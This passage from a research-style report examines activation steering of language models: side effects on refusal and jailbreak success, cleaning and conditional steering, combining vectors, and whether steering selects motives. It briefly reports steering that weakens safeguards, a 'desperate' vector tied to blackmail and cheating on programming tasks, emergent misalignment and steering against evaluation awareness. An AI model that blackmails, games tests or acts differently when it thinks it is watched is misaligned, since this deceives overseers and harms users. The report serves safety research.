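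Korznikov and colleagues found that random vectors can also weaken refusal and increase compliance with harmful requests, which gives some support to the general damage explanation. General damage would also explain why Llama became less safe whether Li and Kasneci added or subtracted their vectors. But when Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with random features of matched length in its honeypot tests, the model took no misaligned actions. The results may differ because a safeguard in a small open model is easier to disturb than a frontier model's conduct.

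The secure-code vector is another control, and its zero rate suggests that not every steering vector has the same effect. However, Cao and colleagues did not scale the vectors to equal length, so the secure-code vector may have had a zero rate because it steered the model less strongly.

Capability tests mostly suggest that steering does not cause general damage. In Siu and colleagues' experiments, reasoning scores changed by only about one point, while social behaviours changed by up to 12.9. The comparison is slightly biased towards finding little damage, because the researchers had already discarded the edits that most disturbed ordinary answers. Scores on some of the tests also could not have fallen much. The unsteered Llama answered 26% of questions about long texts correctly, which is about the rate expected from guessing among four options. Steering at high strength clearly does cause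 damage, as the incoherent answers from Qwen3.5-27B show.

If dispositions shared a cause, such as the model's overall character, good traits should rise and fall together. Cao and colleagues' results fit this, because training on code, medicine, finance and sport led to the same willingness to help with harmful requests. Siu and colleagues' results fit less well, because two of the methods they used to steer Llama towards better moral judgement also made it more prejudiced and more likely to invent facts.

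When Cao and colleagues kept only one dimension of their steering vectors, no answers were misaligned. The rate rose as they kept more dimensions and levelled off at about ten, which suggests that the effect does not come from a single direction for bad character. The result is compatible with Soligo and colleagues' rank-one adapter, since later layers can turn a change in one dimension into changes in many.

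### Cleaning the vector

Li and Kasneci tested whether the part of a steering vector that weakens safeguards can be removed. They used gradient descent to find a direction r of length one, then removed the vector's component along r. They optimized r so that this removal would restore refusal of harmful requests while keeping the steered text close to what the original vector produced and not increasing refusals of harmless requests. The table shows the average attack success rate over three steered behaviours and seven test conditions.

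| Condition | Qwen 2.5 7B (%) | Qwen 2.5 14B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Standard refusal direction removed from the vector | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Cleaned vector | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

The cleaned vectors kept on average 105%, 88% and 113% of the intended effect in the three models. They also held up against three kinds of attack that the search had not used. The main drawback was that refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous rose by up to about four points. Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful and useful parts of a steering vector are largely separable.

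This is good evidence that the intended effect can occur without the side effect, but it doesn't quite show that the original vector contained a harmful component. Subtracting a component along a learned direction can introduce a new effect. Take v = (2,0), where the first coordinate is the intended trait and the second is compliance with harmful requests. If the learned direction is r = (0.6, 0.8), then v·r = 1.2 and the cleaned vector is (2,0) − (0.72, 0.96) = (1.28, −0.96). The subtraction has added a push against compliance, which the original vector did not affect.

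The cleaned vectors may work partly by counteracting the side effect. With them, both Qwen models became harder to attack than they were without steering, which is more than one would expect from removing a fault. When Li and Kasneci dropped both limits on the search for one of the Llama vectors, false refusals rose by 50 points.

Even so, the evidence suggests that many steering vectors combine several separate components, at least in small models and at moderate strength. A shared cause remains plausible for emergent misalignment, where nobody has yet shown that a cleaned vector still makes a model write insecure code without the other misaligned behaviour.

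### Steering only on relevant inputs

Another remedy is to leave the vector as it is and use it less often. In conditional steering, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024, the software compares the prompt's activations with a condition vector c and steers only if they are similar enough:

if cos(h, c) > τ, replace h by h + αv; otherwise leave h unchanged

With c = (1,0) and τ = 0.5, an activation of (3,4) has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with c and gets the steering vector, while (1,4) has a similarity of about 0.24 and does not. Activation capping is also selective, but it depends on the model's position along the Assistant Axis rather than the prompt's subject.

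Siu and colleagues compared conditional steering with their standard procedure, which discards edits that disturb ordinary answers, and with the same procedure without that filter. Dropping the filter made steering more effective against refusal and hallucination but often more than doubled entanglement. For refusal, conditional steering was as effective as unfiltered steering, with entanglement close to that of the standard procedure. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective of the three and added only a little entanglement.

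Conditional steering did worse on bias, because the test questions resembled ordinary instructions and the condition triggered too often. It also failed to protect Llama from side effects when the steering targeted answers that contradict a supplied text. The steered model was still partly jailbroken, much more openly prejudiced and worse at moral questions.

A low entanglement score for conditional steering mostly reflects how well the condition excludes prompts that don't need steering. When the condition triggers, the vector has the same side effects as it would without the condition. The method therefore suits behaviours with a recognisable subject, such as requests for weapons. Power-seeking would be harder to target, because an agent can pursue power while responding to prompts about budgets and schedules that look like ordinary office work.

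## Combining steering vectors, and whether dispositions are separate parts

Developers will rarely want only one edit. A company might add several vectors at once to try to make its model more honest and less power-seeking without making it refuse more often. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a Hyperdimensional essay on interpretability research, describes the hope that with good enough tools, engineers could turn down the parts of a model that produce cheating and deception and turn up the good ones. This can only work if the model has separate parts responsible for these behaviors.

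### What separability would require

Two dispositions are separable if three things hold:

- One edit changes the first disposition and leaves the second where it was.
- Another edit changes the second and leaves the first where it was.
- The two edits together give the sum of their separate effects.

The table shows a model that passes. The scores are invented and run from 0 to 100.

| | No power edit | Power edit |
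|---|---|---|
| No honesty edit | Honesty 50, power-seeking 40 | Honesty 50, power-seeking 25 |
| Honesty edit | Honesty 70, power-seeking 40 | Honesty 70, power-seeking 25 |

The honesty edit adds 20 points of honesty in both columns, and the power edit takes off 15 points of power-seeking in both rows. A single number checks the third condition:

interaction = both edits − honesty edit alone − power edit alone + neither

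For honesty, the interaction is 70 − 70 − 50 + 50 = 0. If honesty in the bottom right-hand cell were 55 instead, the interaction would be 55 − 70 − 50 + 50 = −15. The power edit would then remove three quarters of the 20-point gain in honesty, even though it has no effect on honesty on its own. Testing each edit separately would not reveal this.

Whether effects add up also depends on the scale used to measure them. If a model refuses half the time, an edit that adds 2 to the logit of refusing brings refusals to 88%, and a second edit of the same size brings them to 98%. The effects add exactly in logits, but in percentages the second edit seems to do much less than the first. When refusal rates are close to 0% or 100%, a combined effect that falls short of the sum may therefore reflect only the percentage scale, not an interaction between the edits.

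Neuropsychologists call the pattern in the first two conditions a double dissociation. After brain surgery in 1953, a patient known as H.M. could still repeat a short string of digits but could no longer form lasting memories of events. K.F., whose case dates from around 1970, could repeat only a digit or two, but his long-term learning was normal. H.M.'s case alone would prove little, because lasting memory might simply be the harder task and suffer first from any damage, but K.F.'s case rules out that explanation.

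Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that a system has separate parts. In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut damaged a small artificial network that linked written words to their meanings. Damage in one place impaired the network more on concrete words, and damage in another more on abstract ones, though neither place handled only one kind of word.

The evidence from language models is mostly weaker than this. Edits can change refusal without changing a model's judgement of harm, but edits to that judgement also change refusal, so the dissociation runs in only one direction. Turner's two maze vectors combined well, but one steered the agent away from the cheese and the other towards the corner. Since both favoured the same route, their combined success is little evidence that the two aims can change independently.

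### Five hundred concepts and one recipe

The broadest evidence for separate directions comes from *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), a preprint whose final version appeared in *Science* in February 2026. Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Enric Boix-Adserà and Mikhail Belkin looked for 512 concepts in large open models, including versions of Llama and DeepSeek. The concepts fall into five classes: fears (of marriage, insects or buttons), experts (a medievalist), moods (boastful, detachedly amused), places someone might love (Boston, Kuala Lumpur) and personas (Ada Lovelace). These examples come from MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*.

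The recipe is the same for every concept.

1. Ask the model what it makes of several hundred general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it". For half of them, first tell it to play, say, someone who is afraid of marriage.
2. Record the activation at one of the last tokens of each prompt, at every layer.
3. At each layer, train a predictor to work out from the activation whether the prompt contained the instruction.
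4. Find the direction to which the predictor is most sensitive, and add a multiple of it to the model's activations while it writes.

The predictor is a recursive feature machine, an algorithm that some of the same researchers had developed earlier. For the fourth step, they take the predictor's gradient g at each activation, which is the direction in which a small change would alter the prediction most. They then form a matrix from all the gradients:

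M = average of g gᵀ

The concept vector is the main axis of M (its top eigenvector). If the predictor responds only to the first coordinate, every gradient has a second coordinate of zero, as in (3,0) and (1,0). With those two gradients, M has a single non-zero entry, (9 + 1)/2 = 5, in its top left corner, and its main axis is (1,0). A difference of means would also pick up any other difference between the two sets of prompts.

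UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* reports that steering vectors could be combined so that a model's text showed more than one concept at once. The vectors also worked in languages such as Chinese and Hindi. Newer and larger models were easier to steer. Finding and applying a vector took less than a minute on one graphics processor and required fewer than 500 examples.

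That last result is what we would expect if the concepts were separable, but it covers only part of the definition. A combined vector that brings out two concepts roughly satisfies the third condition. The first two conditions concern what doesn't change, and a score for whether a response fits the intended concept doesn't measure that. When Siu and colleagues measured the untargeted behaviours of small models, they found many changes.

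Nearly all of the 512 concepts are subjects, moods or characters. A model steered towards a fear of marriage writes like somebody who is afraid of marriage, as an actor might. A motive to avoid marriage would show up in actions, for instance if an agent repeatedly made excuses not to book a registry office for a wedding. Subjects, moods and characters are the easy case for separability, since any competent writer can write about Boston in a boastful tone.

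Larger models looked more steerable on this test, which is some evidence against the suspicion that cleanly separated directions occur only in small models. But larger models also have more information about Ada Lovelace and imitate her better, so they would probably look more steerable here even if their dispositions were no more separate.

### How much depends on the recipe

*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) later showed that these success rates are sensitive to which token's activation is recorded in the second step. The researchers reran the 512 concepts on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, changing only that token. All the candidates are formatting tokens at the end of the prompt. The table gives the percentage of concepts that they could steer with three ways of choosing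 the token.

| Class | Marker that closes the header | Marker that opens the header | Token chosen at each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moods | 99.0 | 72.5 | 99.0 |
| Experts | 54.7 | 36.3 | 78.6 |
| Places | 20.0 | 76.7 | 77.9 |
| Fears | 10.3 | 74.5 | 72.7 |
| Personas | 62.5 | 46.4 | 62.7 |
| Average | 49.3 | 61.3 | 78.2 |

The *Science* study had used the marker that closes the header. With that token, only about a tenth of the fears were steerable, compared with three quarters for a token two places earlier. For the other two candidates, the word "assistant" and the final newline, about 27% and 40% were steerable on average.

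For the last column, Davarmanesh and colleagues chose, at each layer, the token that attended most strongly to the instruction that calls up the concept. They reasoned that a token attending to "someone who is afraid of marriage" probably carries information about that concept. They also trained the predictor on how strongly a token attends to the instruction, instead of on a yes-or-no label, and steered only the layers where that attention was reliably high. These two changes brought the success rate to about 95%.

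So steering may fail for a concept only because the method was poor. Several of the more negative results in this field, such as the dispositions that Tan and colleagues could hardly change, might look different with another method, though their own search for a better layer didn't help. Comparisons between models may also depend on the method. If one fixed token happens to suit the larger models better, they will seem more steerable for reasons unrelated to how they organise their concepts.

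### Steering with one neuron

All these vectors are things that researchers construct. A model also comes with directions of its own. Each neuron in a feed-forward network computes one number, a, and has a fixed list of output weights, w, which training has set. It adds their product to the residual stream:

contribution of one neuron = a × w

Raising a by hand therefore adds a multiple of w, which is ordinary activation addition without the need to construct a vector. In November 2026, researchers in Anthropic's Fellows programme reported that steering with single neurons works about as well as trained methods.

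If that holds up, it is better evidence for separate parts than another way of constructing vectors would be, because a neuron is a component of the network. It would also fit an essay from that October in which Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed many researchers' conclusion that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. One well-known neuron in an image model responds to both the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata thinks it detects pointed things. It also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

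In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2-XL. Using modern AI tools, he now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, he puts the share at roughly 90%, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi collects reactions ranging from delight to indifference and warns against reading the figures as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, since they don't measure the same thing.

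Cammarata's claim is about what makes individual neurons active. Even if every neuron responded to a clear concept, such as pointed objects, a disposition such as honesty could be spread over thousands of them. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, makes the related point in the same newspaper report that the neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. His example is deliberately silly, but knowing what each part does alone isn't enough to work out what two parts do together.

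A single neuron can steer a model well by luck. A model with hundreds of thousands of neurons provides as many ready-made vectors, and the best of them will often do well at a given task. To guard against this, researchers have to pick the neuron on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another. Even then, they have shown only that the neuron can change the behaviour, not that the behaviour normally depends on it.

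### One direction that steers for four tasks

The worry about combinations stopped being hypothetical in November 2026. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, attacks two ideas that Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, had set out as the content of that hypothesis two years earlier:

- Intensity as scaling: a longer vector in the same direction means more of the same feature, or more confidence that it is present.
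- Composition as addition: a network represents two features together by adding their vectors.

Nearly everyone who uses steering vectors expects that raising a vector's coefficient will strengthen its effect and that adding two vectors will combine their effects. For example, an operator who adds a formality vector to a cheerfulness vector expects the model to be both cheerful and formal.

In Hewitt's first experiment, a single vector v steers a common language model toward four different behaviours, depending only on how much of v he adds. One is writing responses that another model will judge negative in sentiment. At strength α₁ the vector produces only the first behaviour, at α₂ only the second, and so on.

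It isn't hard to see how a network could do this. Suppose that a later layer combines three units, each of which replaces negative numbers with zero:

response(α) = ReLU(α − 1) − 2 × ReLU(α − 2) + ReLU(α − 3)

At α = 2 the response is 1 − 0 + 0 = 1. At α = 4 it is 3 − 4 + 1 = 0. A second trio with thresholds 3, 4 and 5 gives 0 at α = 2 and 1 at α = 4. With two more trios, four strengths would have four separate effects. Feed-forward networks consist of very many units much like these.

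In the second experiment, two vectors each steer for their own task, but their sum steers for an unrelated third task. A toy version needs only two coordinates, x and y, with task 1 depending on ReLU(x − y), task 2 on ReLU(y − x), and task 3 on ReLU(x + y − 1).

| Vector added | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ = (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v₂ = (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| v₁ + v₂ = (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

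The two vectors in this table fully meet the first two conditions for separability but fail the third as badly as possible. Someone who tested each vector only on its own would have concluded that they were safe to combine.

### Whether the vectors are too unnatural to count

Hewitt found his vectors by gradient descent, adjusting them to make the desired responses more likely while penalising large changes to the model's predictions. One objection is that such vectors are artefacts of the optimisation. Subramani and colleagues had already shown that, with enough optimisation, some vector will make GPT-2 output almost any sentence, and nobody concluded that GPT-2 has a direction for each of those sentences. On this view, Hewitt's vectors are inputs that never occur in ordinary use, so they provide no evidence about the features the model does use.

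He anticipates this and disagrees. He sees no reason to call a difference of means natural, since an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is an odd object too. Vectors found by gradient descent also steer better, with less damage to text quality. He gives the same reply to Africa (2026), which argues that differences of means have some claim to be natural. He says anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define it formally and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples, though he allows that such a definition may exist.

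His challenge is fair, but better steering is only weak evidence for his view, because an intervention can work well without revealing how the network is organized. A direction is presumably natural if the network itself uses it, meaning that its activations move along the direction when the concept is present and its later layers respond. Researchers can check the first condition by testing whether the direction also detects the concept.

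*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports a test of this kind on 11 tasks. It compares the directions that a recursive feature machine finds with those that two finetuning methods learn, using each to detect concepts from the activation at a prompt's last token. The recursive feature machine's directions detected concepts reliably, while the finetuned directions were mainly good for steering. The complaint would have some force if Hewitt's vectors detected nothing, but he would have won the argument if they detected all four tasks at four different strengths.

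There is some evidence that networks learn representations in which a vector's meaning depends on its length, even when no one has optimised a vector to produce this effect. Hewitt cites Csordás and colleagues (2024), who trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence. Some of the networks stored the items at different magnitudes, like the layers of an onion. Those networks are very different from a chat model, however, and Hewitt wanted an example closer to ordinary steering.

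The naturalness of steering vectors may matter less for safety than either side suggests. Adding two vectors at once probably puts the model into a state that never occurred in training, however the vectors were made and even if each is natural on its own.

### Combining ordinary vectors

Van der Weij and colleagues (2024) tried to combine vectors for behaviours such as wealth-seeking and short-sightedness. Merging several vectors into one mostly failed, but adding each at a different place in the network looked more promising. Hewitt reports that Hong and colleagues (2026) also found it hard to steer for several concepts reliably, and that both teams offer ways to improve such steering.

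These failures have simpler possible explanations than exotic geometry. Two vectors of length 5 add up to one of length 7.1 if they are at right angles, and one of length 10 if they point the same way. A strength that is safe for each vector alone may therefore be too much when both are added, and strong steering is known to ruin a model's text. The vectors may also overlap, as cheerfulness and formality did in the earlier example. Adding them at different layers lets the network partly process one before the next is added, which may be why it helped.

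These results and the *Science* study's success come from different tasks. Blending a mood with a persona is a matter of style, and the two rarely conflict. Wealth-seeking and short-sightedness are dispositions that can conflict in a single decision, because getting rich usually takes patience. A safety engineer would need to combine dispositions that can conflict, and that kind of combination has the worse record.

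If ten edits are separable, ten tests would be enough. If any two might interact, there are 45 pairs to test, and if larger groups might interact too, there are 1,024 combinations, including the one with no edits.

### Strong and weak linearity

Hewitt uses Smith's (2024) distinction between the strong linear representation hypothesis, which covers *all* of a network's features, and the weak one, which covers only some. He accepts that his experiments don't refute the weak version, since a network that responds strangely to one direction may respond to many others as the hypothesis predicts.

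Some cases fall in between. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a ring, which takes two directions to represent. Scaling can't stand for intensity here, because "more Monday" has no meaning, but a simple linear readout of the two directions still recovers the day. Hewitt regards this structure as richer but still fairly tame.

The weak version of the hypothesis can explain why steering works as often as it does, but it doesn't support the plan at the start of this section. That plan needs the *particular* features behind deception or power-seeking to be directions, and it needs adding their vectors to combine their effects. Nor does the weak version support the claim that a list of directions is complete. An engineer who had suppressed every linear feature for deceit would still have no grounds for thinking that nothing else in the network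 produces it. Hewitt recommends that researchers stop relying on the hypothesis for intuition and test each intervention hard. That seems right even if his vectors are unusual cases, since the tests take little effort compared with the harm a mistake could do.

### A handle is not always a part

Steering experiments find handles, which are things that change a system's behaviour when someone manipulates them. Finding a handle does not by itself show that it is a part of the system that helps produce the behaviour when nobody interferes. For example, turning off the lights in a restaurant will stop a waiter from recommending the fish, even though the lights aren't the part of him that produces the recommendation.

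*Neuron Persona Library* took a model with 442,368 neurons, pushed each one alone, first up and then down, and asked "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. About as many replies were off topic. The model's usual answer probably depends on a balance that can be upset from many places, since it seems unlikely that tens of thousands of neurons each contain its identity.

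*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* gives a smaller hint of the same thing in a footnote. Steering along the 10th, 100th or 1,000th coordinate of the activation works about as well as steering along the first on every task, so the coordinate itself probably has little to do with the concept.

Some directions can also be used to detect a concept but not to steer, as Zou and colleagues found. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes groups of similar-looking features of which only one changes the model's behaviour. A feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will. Anthropic asks readers to treat these findings like preliminary results at a lab meeting, but they make sense, because whether steering has any effect depends on how later parts of the network respond to it.

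To show that something in a model is a separate part, researchers need to do more than steer with it. They also need to remove it and see the behaviour weaken, check that it is active when the behaviour occurs naturally, and preferably trace its effects through the later layers. The work on the maze agent's cheese channels did some of this. It found that the 11 channels were useful for steering the agent, but that the agent also had other ways of detecting cheese, which nobody found.

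A complete inventory of a network's parts would settle whether dispositions are separate, and for several years Anthropic's interpretability team had this as its long-term aim. In December 2026 the team said it had shifted away from trying to decompose networks fully. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an outsider's account of the field's earlier disappointments. Different teams mapped the same model and got different features. A feature that seemed to mean "God" turned out to respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no such connection. These setbacks don't prove that networks lack parts, but a full list is unlikely soon, so claims about separate dispositions will have to rest on experiments with particular behaviours.

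### Three pictures of motivation

What those experiments should find depends on how a model's motives are organised. There are at least three pictures.

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022, with human values as their main example. Under the theory, reward strengthens whatever processing led up to it, in the circumstances where it occurred. Over time this produces a collection of drives, or shards, each active in certain situations and directed at certain results. For example, someone may have a drive for pastry that becomes active outside a bakery but not in a meeting. Turner later supervised the maze experiments, where an agent went for cheese when it was near and for the corner otherwise, much as if it had two shards.

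On this view, a single drive should be editable without much damage to the others, but only in the situations that activate it. The drives also need not match the words people use for them. "Honesty" might be three separate drives, against inventing facts, flattering users and hiding mistakes, and a general honesty vector would then only partly align with each. *Concept definitions*, a web page that documents a set of 20 steering concepts, scores each concept by how much its direction changes from one question to the next. A score near 1 means that the direction is stable, and concepts with higher scores are harder to steer with one vector. Shard theory would predict that directions change between questions, but the changes could also arise because different questions call for different wording.

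The second picture is that traits come in bundles, as the traits of a character. Emergent misalignment and the Assistant Axis give it some support. If it is right, editing one trait should also change others, and the changes should make sense together as a switch to a different character. Two edits that suggest the same character should also have less effect together than the sum of their separate effects, because once the first has the model playing that character, the second has little to add. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes an automated method that finds a separate vector for any trait with a name and a description, such as "evil". This is compatible with bundles, since traits can have separate vectors and still be related.

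Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue for a third picture, in which a large model has one fairly coherent set of preferences. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility to each outcome, with some randomness around an average μ and a spread σ:

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of averages will fit its choices well. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved as models became larger and more capable, and that larger models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes.

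If a model's preferences are coherent, changing how much it values an outcome should also change how much it values every means to that outcome. A model that comes to care less about money should care less about promotions, insofar as it wanted them for the pay. But a coherent model can still have preferences that change separately. Suppose a model gives tea a utility of 3, coffee 2 and water 1. Raising water to 4 makes it the model's first choice, but the model still prefers tea to coffee, and its preferences are as consistent as before. So a coherent model could be quite easy to edit one value at a time, provided somebody could find where the value is stored and the edit carried over to the means to the valued outcome.

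The preference experiment on Claude fits this third picture reasonably well. Adding "blissful" to half of the activities changed their scores by a fairly predictable amount, much as raising their utilities would. But fitting a scale to choices between pairs is a weak test of motive. The choices of Brown and Young's small maze agents also fitted a single ranking, and nobody would credit those agents with a considered view of the world. The reversals that Tan and colleagues found when an answer moved from A to B fit none of the three pictures and are probably faults in the vectors.

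The pictures can also each be partly true. A character might consist of many drives that happen to support one another, and a model might become more coherent as it grows. Most of the evidence comes from models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so if coherence does increase with size, these results could be a poor guide to larger models.

An experiment based on the invented table of honesty and power-seeking would help to tell these three views apart. Researchers would give an agent long tasks in several settings, such as managing a budget or reporting on its own mistakes. They would run each task with no edit, with the honesty edit alone, with the power-seeking edit alone, and with both. Shard theory predicts that an edit that works in the budget task may fail in the reporting task. If dispositions come bundled into characters, the honesty edit alone should also lower power-seeking, and the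 two edits together should have less effect than the sum of their separate effects. If the agent has coherent preferences, making it care less about power should also make it stop seeking the allies and spare funds that would have brought it power, in every setting where it can see the connection.

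## Whether editing activations counts as motivation selection

No one seems to have run the experiment on honesty and power-seeking just described, so a verdict on motivation selection has to rest on narrower experiments. The table sorts the main edits by when they happen, what they seem to change and how widely the effect holds. "Neither" in the last column means the evidence suggests the edit changed an output, habit, belief or temporary state, none of which fits either of Bostrom's classes.

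| Edit | When | What it seems to change | How widely the effect holds | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting one maze channel by hand | Run time | Belief about where the cheese is | Many mazes, but weaker far from the corner | Neither |
| Adding the top-right vector to the maze agent | Run time | The pull of the corner, or the belief that a path leads there | Often works in mazes with other walls | Possibly motivation selection |
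| Adding a contrast vector for truthfulness | Run time, with a new vector for each question | Which answer the model gives | One test of common misconceptions | Neither |
| Training adapters against power-seeking | Training | Tendency to choose acts that gain power | 30 text games, with a small effect | Possibly motivation selection |
| Contrastive activation addition | Run time | Several tendencies at once | Reverses on almost half the questions in some datasets | Neither |
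| Removing the refusal direction | Run time | Disposition to refuse | Most harmful requests, though other kinds of refusal partly survive | Neither |
| Representation rerouting | Training | Access to the ability to write harmful text | Kinds of harm similar to those in training | Capability control |
| Capping along the Assistant Axis | Run time | How far the model can leave its usual character | Role-play jailbreaks and a handful of long conversations | Partly motivation selection |
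| Adding "desperate" to Claude | Run time | A passing state, or a belief about how bad things are | Blackmail and cheating on programming tasks | Neither |
| Adding "blissful" to some activities | Run time | How good an activity seems | Choices between pairs of activities that Claude never had to carry out | Close to motivation selection |
| Steering Claude against evaluation awareness | Run time | Belief that it is being tested | Several tests, mostly with small effects | Neither |

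Several edits count as "neither" because they plant or weaken a belief, which leaves the system's motives and abilities as they were.

Nothing in the table is a clear case of motivation selection. Either run-time edits can't change a model's motivations, or researchers haven't yet tested an edit in a way that would show such a change. To decide between these explanations, we need an account of what it means for a model to have a motivation.

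### Wanting as a disposition to act

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory of desire treats it as a disposition to act. In the simplest version, to want something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. Somebody who wants tea usually also enjoys the thought of it and often thinks about it, but on this theory those are side effects. Pineda-Oliva's *Defending the motivational theory of desire* defends much the same view against rival theories.

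If a theory of this kind is right, the argument that steering can select motives is short:

1. To want an outcome is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes will bring it about.
2. An edit to activations can change which outcomes a model is disposed to bring about, in many situations, without changing its beliefs.
3. Such an edit changes what the model wants.
4. Making such an edit to keep the model safe is motivation selection.

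The first step mentions belief because the simplest version, which leaves it out, implies that a person who tends to stutter wants to stutter. Claude Opus 4.6 had something like a stutter when it kept writing 48 and complaining that it was doing so by accident. Philosophers such as Michael Smith avoid this implication by tying desire to what the agent believes. Someone who wants a mango is disposed to try the fridge, the shop or a friend, depending on where they think a mango is. This account is close to the thin sense of motive, and it too implies that the misled maze agent still wanted cheese.

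Dennis Stampe gives a counterexample to the repaired version. A tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and he gets so nervous that he serves in exactly that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will bring about a double fault, but he doesn't want one. A model steered with "desperate" might likewise represent failure as close and fail because of it. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid this problem by defining a desire as a state whose function is to produce action, since the player's nervous belief has no such function. But a state's function depends on its history, and a steering vector's history is unusual because an engineer added it for the engineer's purposes, whereas the model's own states were shaped by training.

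Moods are a further difficulty for theories that equate the strength of a desire with the strength of a disposition. A parent may be readier to help a child when cheerful and wide awake than when sleepy, but sleepiness doesn't make the parent care less about the child. Such theories can't easily account for this. Adding a "calm" or "desperate" vector to Claude looks like a change of mood, so the theory that most easily counts steering as a change of motive is also one that doesn't easily distinguish motives from moods. Its defenders can reply that a desire is a disposition to act when all else is equal, but they would then have to say whether a steering vector is part of "all else". Ashwell (2014) calls the objections to dispositional theories pressing, but thinks that recent work on dispositions may undermine some of the assumptions those objections rely on.

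Other theories treat the same edit differently. The middle column below follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the last column gives this report's inference about what each theory would require of the experiment in which researchers added "blissful" to descriptions of activities.

| Theory | To want something is | What the "blissful" edit would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Action | To be disposed to do what one believes will bring it about | Make Claude seek the activity by different routes |
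| Pleasure | To be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming to be so | Make Claude enjoy the activity, which nobody knows how to check |
| Goodness | For it to appear good | Make the activity appear good, which it arguably did |
| Attention | To keep having one's attention drawn to reasons for it | Make reasons for the activity keep coming up |
| Learning | To use representations of it to drive reward-based learning | Change what Claude learns from, which is impossible while its weights are fixed |
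| Holistic | To have enough of these features together | Do several of these things at once |

Whether anyone has already changed a model's desires depends partly on which philosophical account of desire is right. The preference experiment may have done so if wanting something means that it seems good to you. But if desire is part of a learning mechanism, no run-time edit to a model with fixed weights can change what it desires.

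For safety, the action-based theory seems the right one to use, because a developer has to worry about what a system will do and how. Its test is also hard to meet. The second step of the argument is empirical, and so far nobody has shown a run-time edit that makes a model pursue a new outcome by different routes in different situations.

### A motive that ends with the edit

One might think that a real motive would outlast the edit that produced it.

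A desire can be real even if it is brief, like a craving for tea that passes in ten minutes. Philosophers distinguish occurrent desires, which are affecting a person now, from standing desires, such as wanting new skates for three months but thinking about them only occasionally. A run-time edit might produce an occurrent desire without a standing one. It might also activate a standing desire the model already had, which would be different from giving it a new one.

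The line between a run-time edit and a permanent change is also thinner than it looks. The last step of a feed-forward network multiplies its internal activations a by a matrix W and adds a fixed list of numbers b. If an operator adds αv to the result at every token, the sum is:

(Wa + b) + αv = Wa + (b + αv)

An engineer can therefore store b + αv in the model in place of b. Many models have no b, but an engineer can add one. The model will then behave exactly as the steered one did, without anyone editing its activations while it runs. If storing the vector doesn't turn a nudge into a motive, then being temporary isn't what kept the nudge from being a motive. Changes to weights can be shallow too, as those made by the unlearning methods that Shone and Dunlap examined seem to be.

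The engineer Goedecke pointed out in May 2026 that prompts also change a model's activations, with much finer control than steering. A system prompt with an instruction to protect a customer's privacy can shape everything the model does in a conversation, but its influence ends when the conversation does. If steering gives a model no new motive because its effect is temporary, the same is true of prompting.

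Prompts and some steering vectors may give a model a new instruction without changing its motives. A waiter whose boss tells him to push the lobster may do so all evening because he wants to keep his job, as he did before. Chat models learn in training to follow instructions, so a prompt may work in the same way, and so may some steering vectors. Zou and colleagues derived their honesty direction from such instructions, so adding it may be rather like telling the model to be honest. The edit would then change the model's impression of what somebody has asked for. Researchers could test this by explicitly instructing the steered model to lie, using a source that it normally obeys over others. If the vector only works like an instruction, the real instruction should override it about as easily as it overrides a written one.

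The objection from persistence therefore fails as a claim about what motives are. Persistence still matters in practice, because developers who rely on a system's good motives need those motives to be present whenever it runs. For example, a steered agent might start a second copy of itself without the steering vector.

### Whether the motive belongs to the model

Even if a steered system has a new motive, the motive might belong to the model and its controller together. Goedecke gives an extreme example about intelligence. Suppose somebody replaces GPT-2's activations at every layer with those of a much stronger model of the same design. The answers improve only because the user is now talking to the stronger model, and GPT-2 itself is no smarter.

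The same can happen with goals. When researchers set channel 55 to match a square of the maze, the choice of square was entirely theirs. If they had moved the false cheese every few steps to lead the mouse somewhere, the plan would also have been theirs, and the mouse would have had no more share in it than a donkey has in the plan of a driver who leads it with a carrot.

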